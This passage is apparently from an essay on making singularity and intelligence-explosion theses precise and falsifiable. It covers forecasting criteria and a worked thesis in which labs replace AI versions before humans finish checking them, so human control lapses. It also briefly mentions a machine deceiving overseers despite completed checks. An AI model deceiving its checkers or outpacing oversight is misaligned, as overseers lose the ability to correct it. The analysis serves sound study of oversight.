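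The inevitability thesis depends less on the unfriendliness thesis than it seems to. Suppose each AI above the human level has only a 1% chance of being unfriendly, so that the unfriendliness thesis is plainly false. If people build 300 such AIs and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is unfriendly is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Whether one unfriendly AI could do great harm would then matter more than how most of the AIs behaved.

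The explosion thesis needs to specify a minimum increase in intelligence, because the words "up to some limit" allow the limit to be low. In one column of the table for Chalmers's argument, each generation's gain is half the size of the last, and intelligence levels off about 21% above the best human. This would still count as an explosion under Danaher's wording, because every machine in the series creates a more intelligent one until the limit.

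Danaher leaves out a date on purpose. He thinks a singularity a thousand years away would still be worth considering now, and that even a 10% chance of an explosion would justify attention. These are reasonable arguments for the subject's importance, but without a date, the thesis can never be proved wrong by an explosion not happening.

### Doing without the word

A more sweeping objection is that people should give up the concept of a singularity because it is too defective for any thesis to use, whichever of three meanings it has. If "singularity" has its literal mathematical meaning, some quantity must become infinite, which happens in equations but probably never in nature. If it is a metaphor for drastic change, the usual evidence is exponential growth, but the same data also fit a logistic curve that levels off. If it is neither, the word is nonsense and so is every claim that contains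 it.

The literal option applies to few people, since hardly anyone expects real infinities. The metaphorical option is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's style of argument. But if the data can't distinguish the two curves, they don't support a confident forecast of levelling off either. The doubt is also temporary, because the two curves eventually separate. And the objection doesn't apply to arguments such as Good's, which don't extrapolate a trend. Nor is a claim nonsense just because it can't be refuted. "Leeds will have a heatwave one day" is impossible to refute but makes sense.

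People who accept the trilemma can still believe that machines will surpass us, because the trilemma is only about the concept of a singularity. It is therefore useful to delete the word "singularity" from a thesis and see what remains. "We are in the singularity" has no content left, unlike "An AI system will design its own successor without human help by 2030", which doesn't need the word.

A term can be useful without a thesis, though. "Industrial Revolution" contains no premises or predictions, yet it gives historians a convenient way to ask why the change began in Britain and what it did to wages. They can disagree about its dates without doubting that it happened. But the mills and steam engines existed before anyone named the period, whereas the singularity was named in advance and may never happen.

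Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence of an intelligence explosion. But nobody can look up how often such explosions have followed from similar conditions, however well the thesis is worded. Engineers designing an unusual bridge have a milder version of this problem. They can't build a hundred copies and count how many collapse, so they test the steel and check the formulas. Researchers can likewise test the premises of a singularity thesis, as Nordhaus did with economic data.

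Tests can show that a thesis's stated premises are true, but they don't reveal a premise that everybody forgot to state. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened. Its steel was sound, but the designers had failed to allow for the way a moderate wind could set the deck twisting. A singularity thesis is more exposed to this problem than a bridge design, because its premises concern conditions that don't exist yet. For example, most of what economists know about the returns to research comes from laboratories staffed by people rather than AI.

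### Turning a phrase into a question

Forecasting websites have to be strict about wording because they score their users. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the exact conditions that decide the answer. One question on Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound as well as text
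- assemble a complicated model car from instructions written for people
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews at the first attempt

The October 2032 forecast is an answer to this question. Two people who disagree about what intelligence is can still bet on that date, which they couldn't do with the phrase "general AI".

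The drawback is that the question is no longer quite about general AI. Since one system must meet every condition, the date depends on whichever condition is met last. Suppose a machine passes the other tests in 2027, takes over AI research in 2029 and finally assembles the model car in 2032. The answer will be 2032, three years after the event that matters most to an intelligence explosion. A machine could also pass every test and still be unable to design a better AI. The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" was about four years earlier, and much of that difference presumably comes from its easier criteria.

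A forecasting website also can't reward someone for correctly predicting that AI will kill everyone soon after it becomes general, because the forecaster would be dead. Forecasting questions therefore work better for the early steps of a singularity thesis than for its most dramatic conclusions.

### One definition rewritten

A popular current definition describes the singularity as an event in which technology grows faster and faster until it escapes human control and changes civilisation unpredictably. The definition has no premises or date. The following is one of many ways to turn it into a thesis.

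The definition needs measures of both growth and control. Growth can be measured by how long AI software takes to double in efficiency, with each doubling counted as a new version. People can be said to control a laboratory's AI as long as they finish checking each version before the next one replaces it. An outside auditor would have to write down in advance what a proper check involves, because otherwise critics could say that laboratories had already lost control.

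Under these choices, three things no longer count as a singularity: an economic boom, the enhancement of human brains, and a loss of control in which a machine deceives people even though they complete every check.

The premises might be these:

1. By the end of 2032, AI systems will do at least 95% of the research at a leading laboratory.
2. With no extra chips, the first doubling after that will take at most eight months, and each of the next five will take at least a fifth less time than the one before.
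3. People will need at least three months to check each version properly, even with help from AI.
4. The laboratory will not delay a new version until people have checked the old one.

The first premise is far from the 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026. The eight-month doubling time in the second is close to the present pace if software efficiency triples every year, but nobody has shown that the doublings would get shorter. The third is a guess, though the slow checking of OpenAI's mathematics papers gives it some support. Together the premises exclude progress that speeds up only because a company buys more chips, and they shorten Chalmers's "within centuries" to a few years.

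The inference is simple arithmetic:

| Doubling | Longest time it can take | Latest completion after AI takes over the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 2 | 6.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 3 | 5.1 months | 19.5 months |
| 4 | 4.1 months | 23.6 months |
| 5 | 3.3 months | 26.9 months |
| 6 | 2.6 months | 29.5 months |

The sixth doubling takes less than three months, so the sixth version is ready before people have finished checking the fifth. The conclusion about control depends on the fourth premise, because without it the laboratory could wait for the checks to finish. In this version of the thesis, people lose control partly because the laboratory decides not to slow down, which rules out the idea that machines would escape control whatever people did.

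The conclusion is that by mid-2035, a leading laboratory will have replaced an AI system before people finished checking it. This is much less dramatic than the original definition. It doesn't require superintelligence or a break in history, so by Eden's 2016 test it isn't a singularity thesis. The more dramatic conclusion would require additional premises.

If the conclusion is true, a law requiring a completed check of every version would delay the laboratory little at first, because the checks would take less time than the doublings. From the sixth doubling onwards, the law would slow progress to one version every three months. A government that expected this could decide beforehand whether to accept the delay.

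Unpredictable change is harder to keep in the thesis because it needs a fifth premise, that unchecked systems will make important decisions outside the laboratory and that forecasters won't foresee the results. The thesis then implies that five-year forecasts will get worse on questions that AI affects heavily. This rules out a future in which nobody checks the systems and life goes on much as expected.

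The last step is to name the observations that would count against the thesis:

| Observation | What it refutes |
|---|---|
| At the end of 2032, people still do more than 5% of the research at every leading laboratory | Premise 1 |
| After AI takes over the research, the second doubling takes longer than the first | Premise 2 |
| AI tools allow people to check a new version properly in two weeks | Premise 3 |
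| Laboratories wait for the checks, by choice or because the law requires it | Premise 4 |
| By the middle of 2035, every leading laboratory has finished checking each version before replacing it | The conclusion |

The thesis has no "absent defeaters" clause, so a defender couldn't excuse a failure in 2035 by pointing to a war or a shortage of electricity. Someone who likes the original definition might still reject the rewrite, perhaps because they were thinking of control over weapons or financial markets. They would then need to supply their own quantity, premises and date. If the rewritten thesis fails, that won't refute the original definition, which contains no prediction.
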